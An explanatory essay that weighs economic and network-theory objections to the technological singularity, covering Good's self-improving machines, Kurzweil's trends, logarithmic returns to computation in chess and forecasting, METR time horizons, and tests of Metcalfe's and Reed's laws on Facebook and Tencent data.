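# Economic and network-based arguments against the technological singularity

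## The singularity claim and the steps it depends on

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological progress becomes so fast that it breaks with all earlier experience. The prediction usually starts from the falling cost of computation. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) estimated in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* that this cost fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Believers in the singularity expect it to keep falling until it sets off runaway growth in intelligence, technology or economic output. Some critics doubt that machines will ever think, and others doubt that chips can keep improving. A third group, largely economists and people who study networks, accepts that computation will keep getting cheaper but disputes that runaway growth will follow.

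The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, narrowed the meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Several of the economic objections claim, in effect, that cheap computation alone produces this kind of glut.

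### Three versions of the claim

The oldest version of the singularity claim is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, each generation faster than the last. It comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

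Good's better-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though Nordhaus and others date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

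Good's argument does not specify how much each machine improves on the one before. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first machine. An intelligence explosion therefore requires the further assumption that the gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next.

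The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the rate of technological progress by extrapolating from the cost of computing. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He argued that the doubling sped up because cheaper computing attracts more money and more researchers, who make it cheaper still. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that a century's worth of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years. That figure follows if each decade is counted at twice the rate of the one before, since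 ten years at twice the current rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years' worth of progress.

In a question-and-answer text for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. He also expected machines to redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, as in Good's loop, but he based the date on the hardware trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, found it unclear why the break should come at a factor of a billion, since the human-level machines that Kurzweil expected well before then ought to be disruptive enough.

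The economic singularity is the version of the claim in which economic growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus dates it from when growth passes 20% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in under four years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The threshold is arbitrary, but it lets economists test the claim against national accounts, and Nordhaus concluded from his own tests on US data that the singularity is not near. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson's report for the funder Coefficient Giving, uses a similar figure. It cites a definition of transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate.

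Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, uses "singularity" to mean a jump from one steady growth rate to a much higher one, rather than endless acceleration. He counts the shift from farming to industry as a singularity that has already happened, because the doubling time of world output fell from about 900 years to about 15.

### Linear, exponential and finite-time growth

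These versions assume different kinds of growth, and arguments about the singularity often go wrong by mixing them up. If a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after ten years, its later values depend on which kind of growth it follows.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Finite-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
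| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 128 | – |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here 0.1. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, here about 1.07, so the doubling time stays at ten years. In the double exponential column, the doublings come faster, with one in the first decade, two in the second and four in the third. Kurzweil claims that computing follows this last pattern, which is very fast but still has a finite value on every date.

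The last column follows the formula 20/(20 − t), where t is the year. The quantity doubles after ten years, again after five, and again after two and a half. These intervals never add up to more than 20 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 20. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil uses the curve y = 1/x, which shoots upwards as x approaches zero, only as an illustration. His growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large".

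Good's loop can produce exponential growth, or growth that is faster or slower than that, depending on how long each redesign takes. If each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last and every redesign takes a year, capability grows exponentially. If a machine that is twice as capable also finishes the next design in half the time, the generations take a year, six months, three months and so on, and capability grows without limit within two years. But later designs may be harder. If difficulty doubles along with capability, each redesign still takes a year and growth is exponential again. If difficulty rises faster than that, growth is slower than exponential.

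In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten saw no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. He argued that exponential growth is common, but almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a comment under the post that although output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, the growth rate itself has risen over longer periods. Annual population growth, for example, rose from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano agreed that no growth rate can rise forever, but thought the important question was whether growth could reach 10% or 100% a year before hitting its limits, since most people would call that a singularity too. He seems right, because showing that growth can't become infinite doesn't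 rule out Nordhaus's figure of 20% a year.

### The chain from cheap computation to faster growth

Fast progress in computers has "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth", as Nordhaus puts it, because people cannot eat electronic output and factories need labour, energy and materials as well as information. Several things must happen in turn before cheaper chips lead to runaway economic growth, and critics have raised a separate objection to each.

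| Step | Objection |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computation gives better results. | On many problems, each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computation as the last. |
| Better results connect more people and machines, and the connections create value. | The value of a network grows more slowly with its size than enthusiasts assume. |
| Better results and more connections lead to more use. | People have limited time and attention and can use only so much. |
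| More use makes computation a larger part of the economy. | If the price falls faster than use rises, spending on computation shrinks and the cheap input loses weight. |
| A larger part in the economy makes total output grow faster. | Computation may be a poor replacement for other inputs, and the tasks that stay slow then hold back the rest. |
| Faster growth pays for more computation and for the inventions that make it cheaper. | Invention may depend on a whole society, so that more machine intelligence does not speed it up in proportion. |

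The last step leads back to the first, and whether growth runs away depends on the strength of the whole loop. Suppose a 1% increase in computation leads, after one pass through the steps, to a further increase of r%. The second pass adds r × r%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r) per cent if r is below 1. The original 1% becomes 2% if r is 0.5, and 10% if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

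Since r is the product of what each step passes on, modest losses accumulate. Six steps that each pass on 90% of the push return only 53% of it. So the objections can succeed together even if none is decisive alone. The same arithmetic can also support the singularity claim, because one step that passes on much more than it receives can make up for several weak ones. This calculation ignores the time each trip around the loop takes and the possibility that a step weakens the further it is pushed. Even if r is below 1, output can keep growing without running away if computation keeps getting cheaper for reasons outside the loop.

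### Three measures the objections rely on

Several of the objections depend on how strongly buyers and producers respond to a lower price. Economists measure this response with two elasticities, and they use a share to measure how much it matters to the whole economy.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. An airline that sells 1,000 tickets at $100 takes in $100,000. If it cuts the fare by 10% to $90 and sells 20% more tickets, the elasticity is 2 and revenue rises to $108,000. If it sells only 5% more, the elasticity is 0.5 and revenue falls to $94,500. A falling price increases total spending on a product when the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it when the elasticity is below 1.

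The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. A taxi firm with ten drivers has little use for a twentieth car, however cheap cars become, so cars and drivers are complements, with σ well below 1. Self-driving cars would make them substitutes, with σ above 1, and cheaper cars would then replace drivers. Because technology can change σ, a value that economists estimate from past data may not hold once machines can do new things.

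A good's value share is the spending on it as a fraction of all spending or income. A household that spends $400 of its monthly $4,000 on food has a food share of 10%. The share measures how much an improvement affects the total, not how much people need the good. Nobody can live without food, but making it 20% cheaper saves this household only 2% of its income. John Quiggin (2005) argued in *Singularity draft review* that computing's share of the economy grows as computing gets cheaper only if the first elasticity, that of demand for computing, is above 1.

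### What the objections leave standing

Someone can doubt the singularity claim and still accept that AI can match people. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote in 1965 that computers would within his own time be able to do anything a man can do. In the same book he expected a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus, who reports both statements, reasons from Simon's premise about what machines would be able to do but disagrees with his economic conclusion. He thinks that machines able to do everything people do would probably make productivity accelerate a great deal.

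An argument that refutes one version of the singularity may not apply to the others. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil claimed that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that between 2002 and 2024 growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil has since replied that GDP leaves out most of the value of free and cheap digital products. Whether or not this reply succeeds, the growth record counts against his economics but has little bearing on Good's loop, because machines in those years were not yet designing their successors unaided.

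The economic version likewise need not depend on an intelligence explosion. Hanson thinks a sudden cascade of self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, but he still expects very rapid growth once machines can do most important mental work about as well as people, regardless of how fast their intelligence rises after that.

Good's version depends on fewer steps in the chain. A machine that improves its own design needs hardware and someone to pay for it, but it does not need consumers who want more computation, or a rising value share. The objections about demand and spending therefore have little force against it. It is much more vulnerable to objections to the first step, where more computation has to produce better results. In 1962 Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that there was none. An editor of the volume added a note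 at the end of his essay saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress on them.

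## How much results improve as computation grows

Later critics turned the worry of Good's editor about intractable problems into a claim about rates. On many problems, they argue, every tenfold increase in computation buys a gain of about the same size. The second gain then costs ten times as much as the first, and the third a hundred times as much. The formula uses a logarithm, which counts how many tens multiply together to make a number, so that log 1,000 is 3:

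performance = a + b log C

Here C is the amount of computation, a is the starting level and b is the gain from ten times as much computation.

Suppose that C doubles every two years. Each doubling adds about 0.3 to log C, so performance rises by the same amount, about 0.3b, every two years. After 20 years, computation has grown 1,024-fold. A result proportional to computation has also grown 1,024-fold, a result that follows the cube root of computation has grown about tenfold, and the logarithmic result has gained ten steps of about 0.3b. Critics have sometimes overlooked that the cube-root result still grows exponentially, although much more slowly than the proportional one.

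### Chess ratings

Ed Felten used chess as his example in the second post of his series for Princeton CITP. A player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's is expected to take 64% of the points in their games. Felten's graph of the best programs' ratings is close to a straight line over more than 30 years, although computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially in that time.

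The structure of the game helps explain this. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, a program must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Using data on 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, Thompson, Ge and Manso found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) that ten times the computation was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, which is the value of b in the formula. Doubling computation therefore adds 73 points, and doubling it every two years adds about 36 points a year, close to the average of 37.6 points a year that the programs gained.

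Felten then asked what would follow if designing better machines were like chess. Good's machine would still improve itself, but its speed of improvement would grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence. At a million times its original intelligence, it would improve only twice as fast as it did at a thousand times, since log 1,000,000 is 6 and log 1,000 is 3. Its intelligence at time T would grow roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten finds this very plausible but admits that nobody knows whether machine design behaves this way. Chess is a search through a fixed tree of moves, and it isn't obvious that machine design is similar.

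### Weather forecasts and Quiggin's correction

John Quiggin's example is weather forecasting. He first mentioned it in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), while looking for a reason why the price elasticity of demand for computation might stay close to 1, and said he still had to work it through. In his draft review the following week, he wrote that linear improvements in forecasting need exponential growth in computation, and that such problems are "polynomial in complexity". A commenter pointed out that polynomial problems need only polynomial increases in computation. Quiggin acknowledged the mistake, and *Singularity review repost* (2012) has "exponential (or worse) in complexity" instead.

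Quiggin's corrected claim is that computers make quick progress on the easier parts of a problem and then advance at best linearly on the exponential part. A problem is polynomial if the work grows with a fixed power of its size n, such as n³, and exponential if n is the exponent, as in 2ⁿ. Doubling the size of an n³ problem takes eight times the work. If computation doubles every two years, the size that a computer can handle doubles every six years, which is slower than the growth in computation but still exponential. With 2ⁿ, each doubling of computation adds only one to n, so a computer that can handle size 50 today can handle 51 in two years and 52 in four.

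Weather forecasting seems to involve both kinds of difficulty. According to Thompson and colleagues, doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. That growth is polynomial, and the European forecasting centre did refine its grid from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. The forecast improves much more slowly, because small errors in the starting conditions grow as the model runs. If those errors double every two days, for example, halving them extends the useful forecast by only two days.

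The three-day temperature forecasts of NOAA, the US weather agency, were off by 5.8°F on average in 1972 and by 3.0°F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a drop in error of about a third of a degree, so at that rate the whole improvement took roughly 300 million times as much computation. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because about nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero.

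Thompson and colleagues found the same shape in three other fields.

| Field | Change with ten times the computation | Share of variation that computation explains | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

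The last two rows are weak evidence. The protein result depends on five systems. The oil result comes from one of the four companies originally planned. It also appears only after correcting for the growing difficulty of finding wells, which lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points a year.

### Thorstad's and Walsh's versions

The philosopher David Thorstad uses these results to argue against an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he claims that on almost any measure, exponential growth in computer capacity has led at best to linear growth in performance. He also points out that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, computers became 33 million times as intelligent in those 50 years, which Thorstad expects many readers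 to find implausible. He asks those who accept it to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why so much more of it should bring a matching increase in the ability to design machines. If intelligence grows less than proportionally, he concludes, it can grow exponentially only if computing capacity grows faster than exponentially.

That conclusion holds for a logarithm but not for every relation weaker than proportional. If intelligence followed the square root of the transistor count, it would still have grown exponentially, doubling every four years instead of every two and rising about 5,700-fold since 1972. Thorstad's slip resembles the one in Quiggin's draft. The transistor count is a good reason to doubt that intelligence is proportional to hardware, but the evidence for a logarithm has to come from the performance data.

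AI research offers examples of weak power laws. Thorstad notes that in studies of scaling laws, a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls as a power of the computation, data and model size that go into it. The exponent can be very small. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times the computation lowers the loss by only 11%. The practical value of a given fall in the loss is a separate question.

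The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that speed alone does not bring intelligence. Adapting a remark of Vinge's, he notes that a dog that thinks faster will still not play chess. He adds that the gains from self-improvement may shrink with each generation, which would stall Good's loop. He also borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that deeper understanding of nature demands ever more specialised knowledge. The problems may then get harder faster than the machines improve. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth.

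Walsh also argues from computational complexity, the theory of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Even exponential growth in computer speed cannot keep up with problems where the work grows faster still. But he concedes that the theory is largely about worst cases, and that AI often relies on methods that usually work. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gives this point more weight in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the best possible length. Complexity theory therefore gives little guidance on what machines can achieve when a nearly perfect answer is enough, and measured performance, as in chess, is better evidence.

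### The choice of scale

Walsh acknowledges that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Felten's readers raised the same objection, and he replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) by describing an alternative rating, ExpElo, which turns differences between Elo ratings into ratios. Both ratings give the same predictions about who will win, but ExpElo rises exponentially whenever Elo rises linearly.

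The chess data look quite different on this second scale, where ratings grow as a power of computation. A lead of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player scores ten times as much as the weaker one, and a lead of 242 points means about four times as much. Ten times the computation adds 242 Elo points, so it multiplies a program's ExpElo rating by about four, which gives an exponent of about 0.6. If computation doubles every two years, ExpElo doubles roughly every three years and four months.

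Felten defended Elo as the natural measure because chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about the singularity, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. This shows that Elo is convenient for human tournaments, but not that going from 2,800 to 3,000 is worth no more than going from 800 to 1,000. One commenter argued that chess results only put players in order, so any numbers assigned to them are arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess but replied that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images that a program gets wrong.

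Chess also has a ceiling on either scale, because no one can do better than perfect play. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of around 3,600, and in 2018 he expected progress to flatten within a few years. The program Stockfish had reached 3,547 by July 2021. Yet the estimated ceiling is about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, the highest rating any human has achieved, and a program at that ceiling would score about 98% against him.

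### Thresholds and repeated contests

The scale is partly a matter of choice, so a better test is how much a gain is worth. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considers tasks where each answer is right or wrong. Suppose people get 5% of cases wrong, while a machine starts at 20% and halves its error rate every two years. For the first four years the machine adds nothing, because people do the job at least as well. Two years later its error rate is 2.5%, and it has already made half of the improvement it can ever make on human performance. Steady technical progress therefore produces a sudden jump in value, followed by a plateau.

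Felten sees nothing like an explosion in this, although he allows that better answers might help with other tasks or lead people to use more of them. A reader asked whether such a step wouldn't itself be a singularity if it happened in more than a few narrow fields. Much of the answer depends on timing. If thousands of tasks crossed the human level within a few years, total output could rise very fast for a while, even if progress on each task soon levelled off.

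Gwern's main reply is that small advantages win contests and add up. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3,358, which is 476 points above Carlsen's peak. About 90 times as much computation would produce that lead on the slope that Thompson and colleagues found. Gwern calculates that Komodo would win about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches. Even one doubling of computation adds 73 points, enough for a program to win about 60% of games against the version before the doubling, ignoring draws. It would then win 69% of five-game matches and 98% of 101-game matches.

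The chess figures bear more on which person, company or machine comes out ahead than on economic growth. An investor with a slightly better model, for example, may get rich largely at the expense of other investors. Another of Gwern's examples does concern output. If scientific success depends on several qualities multiplied together, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity, being 10% better at each of five of them makes a scientist 61% more productive.

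Gwern also compares animal brains: a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. He doubts that intelligence rises anywhere near in proportion to neuron count, but the difference between cats and humans was enough to let humans remake the planet. The comparison is loose because there is no agreed scale for animal intelligence, but it shows that small gains in intelligence per neuron can still have very large consequences.

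Extra computation can also run more copies of the same program. Training a human Go champion takes 15 years or more, but anyone with the hardware can copy the Go program AlphaZero. Ten times the computation runs ten times as many copies, so returns are proportional when measured by the number of copies and logarithmic when measured by the strength of one player.

### Task horizons and the Epoch index

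In 2024 Thorstad challenged believers in the singularity to name a plausible measure on which performance improves exponentially. A candidate appeared in March 2025, when METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, began publishing time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its revised figures, METR (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025). The horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered recent values by up to 20%, equivalent to about a month of growth at the 89-day pace.

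The upper end of the range is uncertain. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks for the revision, but only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. The series therefore can't show whether time horizons have kept growing at the same rate with the latest models.

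The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, rises in something closer to a straight line. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a September 2026 data insight from Epoch AI, the research group behind the index. But Epoch AI also found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

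METR and Epoch AI track many of the same models, so their two curves can hardly contradict each other. Much of the contrast comes from the scale, as with Elo and ExpElo, because the logarithm of a steadily doubling horizon also rises in a straight line. Hours of skilled work have a price, so METR's unit is harder to dismiss as a mathematical trick. But doubling a model's horizon doesn't necessarily double its output, and the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, which is too low for many jobs.

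### More computation or better algorithms

METR's and Epoch AI's trends track progress over time, not against the amount of computation, so neither directly tests the logarithmic formula. Cheaper hardware alone is unlikely to explain METR's trend. At Nordhaus's estimated long-run rate, the computation a dollar buys grows about 2.1-fold a year, while a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Cheaper computation alone could produce that growth only if the horizon rose with nearly the fourth power of computation. Larger budgets and better training methods more likely account for much of it.

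A better algorithm can raise performance as much as a faster computer. If a new program does on one machine what the old program needed ten machines to do, performance rises by b, just as it would with ten times the hardware. When such improvements arrive at a steady exponential pace, the line becomes steeper but stays straight. This fits Felten's graph, where programs and hardware improved together. In one way, his graph is stronger evidence against an intelligence explosion than the formula suggests, because exponential improvement in both produced only a linear rise in Elo.

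It is hard to say how much each input contributed. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computation and 12% to everything else, including algorithms. But programs and computers improved over the same years, so computation's share in a statistical fit includes much of the effect of better programs. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineering tests, such as NOAA's practice of giving a forecast more computing time and checking whether it improves. Such tests can show that computation helps without showing how much of the historical gain it caused.

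One piece of evidence in the paper itself suggests that algorithms mattered a great deal. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov. A later study found that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov's level on an ordinary 100 MHz computer from 1994. In Go, programs typically fall about 400 Elo points above or below the line that computation predicts, which is more than the gain from a tenfold increase in computation. Some of that scatter comes from missing or rough data, but some comes from better methods, such as the search technique that sharply improved Go programs in 2006. The logarithmic formula works best when the same method runs on a bigger machine. None of the five case studies measured how much computation it takes to find a new method.

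## How the value of a network grows with its size

Slow progress on individual machines would matter less if connecting machines and people multiplied their value. Cheaper computation makes connections cheaper. According to several well-known formulas, a network's value also rises faster than its number of members. If each new member added enough value, the network could pay for its own accelerating growth.

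### Counting pairs and groups

Metcalfe's law is the claim that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its members. It is named after Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, a standard for linking nearby computers. *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking* (Metcalfe, 2006) traces the law to a slide from around 1980, which he used to persuade early customers to try networks large enough to be useful. Metcalfe told Kevin Kelly, who wrote *Increasing Returns*, that the idea came to him after he repeatedly failed to get small networks to work.

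The derivation counts pairs. In a network of n members, each can contact n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) possible connections if A calling B and B calling A count separately. Ten members have 90 connections and 100 members have 9,900. For large n the count is practically n², so if every connection is worth the same amount A, the value of the network is

V = A n²

In Metcalfe's account, the cost of a network grows only in proportion to n. If each member costs C to connect, value overtakes cost when A n² = C n, at a size of n = C/A, which Metcalfe called the critical mass. An Ethernet card cost $5,000 in 1980, $1,000 in 1982 and less than $100 by 2006. If a connection is worth $10, the critical mass falls from 500 members to 100 and then to fewer than 10. Cheaper hardware therefore makes many small networks worth building. Metcalfe thought his law applied mostly to networks near this critical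 mass, which is a much weaker claim than saying that value grows with n² at any size.

In *That Sneaky Exponential* (1999), the computer scientist David Reed argued that networks which help people form groups, through mailing lists or chat rooms for example, grow in value like 2ⁿ, where n is the number of members. This claim is known as Reed's law. Reed counted larger groups as well as pairs. Each member is either in a given group or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, and leaving out the empty group and the n groups with one member gives 2ⁿ − n − 1. Three people can form four groups (AB, AC, BC and ABC), ten can form 1,013, and twenty can form more than a million.

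Reed uses "value" to mean the value of being able to connect, whether or not anyone does. People buy phones that can call only the emergency number, for example, even though they hope never to use them. A sceptic had told him that most people use the telephone for a few services and a fixed circle of friends, which makes its value proportional to n. Reed accepted that some of the value grows this way, but replied that the total is a sum, an + bn² + c2ⁿ, in which the fastest-growing term eventually dominates however small its constant. If each member gets $100 a year from fixed services and a hundredth of a cent from each possible connection to another member, the connections are worth more than the services once the network passes a million members.

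This reply assumes that b and c stay constant as the network grows, which is very hard to believe for groups. A network of 300 people allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ groups, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and most of these groups have around 150 members. Nobody could take part in more than a minuscule fraction of them. The average value of a possible group must therefore fall almost as fast as the number of groups rises.

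Reed conceded that what people can pay does not grow like n² or 2ⁿ, because their total money and attention grow only in proportion to n. He expected prices to fall until the network had used up both, while group activities took a growing share from one-to-one exchanges and broadcasting. So Reed's law may be a better guide to how people will use a large network than to how much revenue it will generate.

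### Contacts of unequal value

In *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* (2005), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued that both laws rest on a "fundamental fallacy", the assumption that all connections or all groups are equally valuable. They quoted Thoreau's remark that Maine and Texas, the two ends of a new telegraph line, might have nothing important to communicate.

In their alternative, a member's most valuable contact is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on. This pattern, known as Zipf's law, is familiar from word counts, though it fits even those only roughly. In a sample of about a million words cited by MeatballWiki, a collaborative website about online communities, the most common word appears 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times, so the third count is 41% of the first instead of a third. Word counts are also not evidence of how people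 value their contacts.

If the pattern does hold, the network is worth this much to each member:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

The terms shrink, but each batch contains twice as many as the last. The two terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to about 0.58, the next four to 0.63 and the next eight to 0.66. Each doubling of the network therefore adds about the same amount, approaching 0.69, so the sum grows logarithmically. The network is worth about log n to each member, and n log n to all n members together.

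The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005), a reposted news item, illustrates the difference with two networks of 1,048,576 members each. That number is 2²⁰, so its base-2 logarithm is 20, and each network is worth 20 units per member. The joined network has 2²¹ members and is worth 21 units per member, a gain of 5%. Under Metcalfe's law, joining the networks doubles their total value because each member can reach twice as many people.

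The value of a network with n members may grow like n², n log n or some other function, depending on how quickly value declines from a member's most valuable contact to the least valuable. Weinman (2007) pointed out in *On Metcalfe's Law* that if the decline is fast enough for the sum of these values to approach a limit, the value of the whole network grows only in proportion to n. The same happens if each user reaches a limit on the money or time they can spend on the network. The table compares four rates of decline.

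| Value of a member's contacts | Value to one member | Value of the network | Gain from 1 million to 10 million members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | n | n² | 100-fold |
| 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, 1/√4, … | 2√n | n√n | 32-fold |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | log n | n log n | 12-fold |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | at most 2 | n | 10-fold |

Odlyzko and Tilly have good reason to reject the assumption that all of a person's contacts are equally valuable, since hardly anyone values a stranger as much as a friend. But rejecting it does not establish that a network's value grows as n log n. That growth rate assumes that the values of a person's contacts, ranked from most to least valuable, fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and they could fall faster or more slowly.

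### The argument from mergers

Odlyzko, Tilly and the network researcher Bob Briscoe also drew on the behaviour of network owners in *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* (2006). They reasoned that under Metcalfe's law, all networks using the same technology should be eager to connect with each other. Two networks with m and n members would gain (m + n)² − m² − n², or 2mn, by merging, and each side would get half of this gain even if one network were far larger. Yet many networks have long resisted interconnection, which would seem irrational if the gains were so large and so evenly split.

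The economist Leo Van Hove (2014) replied that the total gain doesn't show how much each member gains. Suppose a network of a million people connects to one of 10,000. Each member of the small network can now reach about a hundred times as many people as before, while each member of the large one can reach only 1% more. The large network's owner has given a small rival almost everything that made the large network attractive, with little benefit to its own members. The owner may well refuse to connect the networks, even if Metcalfe's law is true.

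The record of mergers is mixed. Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who commented on a draft of the 2006 article, noted that separate e-mail networks had disappeared, while instant messaging had mostly remained split into separate networks. In *The Opposite of Metcalfe's Law*, Templeton also doubted that investors had ever relied on the square law. He argued that during the dot-com boom they valued companies in proportion to page views or revenue, and that the critics had not shown that a site with 10,000 members sold for four times as much as one with 5,000.

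### Tests on company data

Metcalfe admitted in 2006 that his law had never been tested numerically, "certainly not by me", and challenged his critics to prove n log n with real network sizes and values. In *Metcalfe's Law after 40 Years of Ethernet*, Metcalfe (2013) fitted his square law to ten years of Facebook data, using revenue as a "surrogate" for value. According to Nagurney (2014), he adjusted the curve with a slider until it gave "a pretty good visual fit".

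Zhang, Liu and Xu (2015), in *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law*, made the comparison more systematic and added Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging services QQ and WeChat. They too used annual revenue to measure value, and they measured size by the number of monthly users. Of the four formulas they tried (n, n log n, n² and 2ⁿ), n² best fitted the data from both companies.

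Two of them, Zhang and Xu, repeated the exercise with later data and added higher powers of n. *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* (2023) reports the following typical errors, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest annual revenue.

| Formula | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 14.84% | 16.85% |
| n log n | 14.32% | 16.43% |
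| n² | 5.65% | 10.91% |
| n³ | 2.55% | 8.48% |
| n⁴ | 6.79% | 7.73% |

These results seem to count against n log n, but the best-fitting formula also changes with the last year of data. For Facebook, n² fits best when the data end between 2010 and 2013, and n³ fits best when they end in 2014 or later. For Tencent, n² fits best until 2016, then n³, and then n⁴ in 2019. If size alone determined value, the exponent should not keep rising as the data cover more years.

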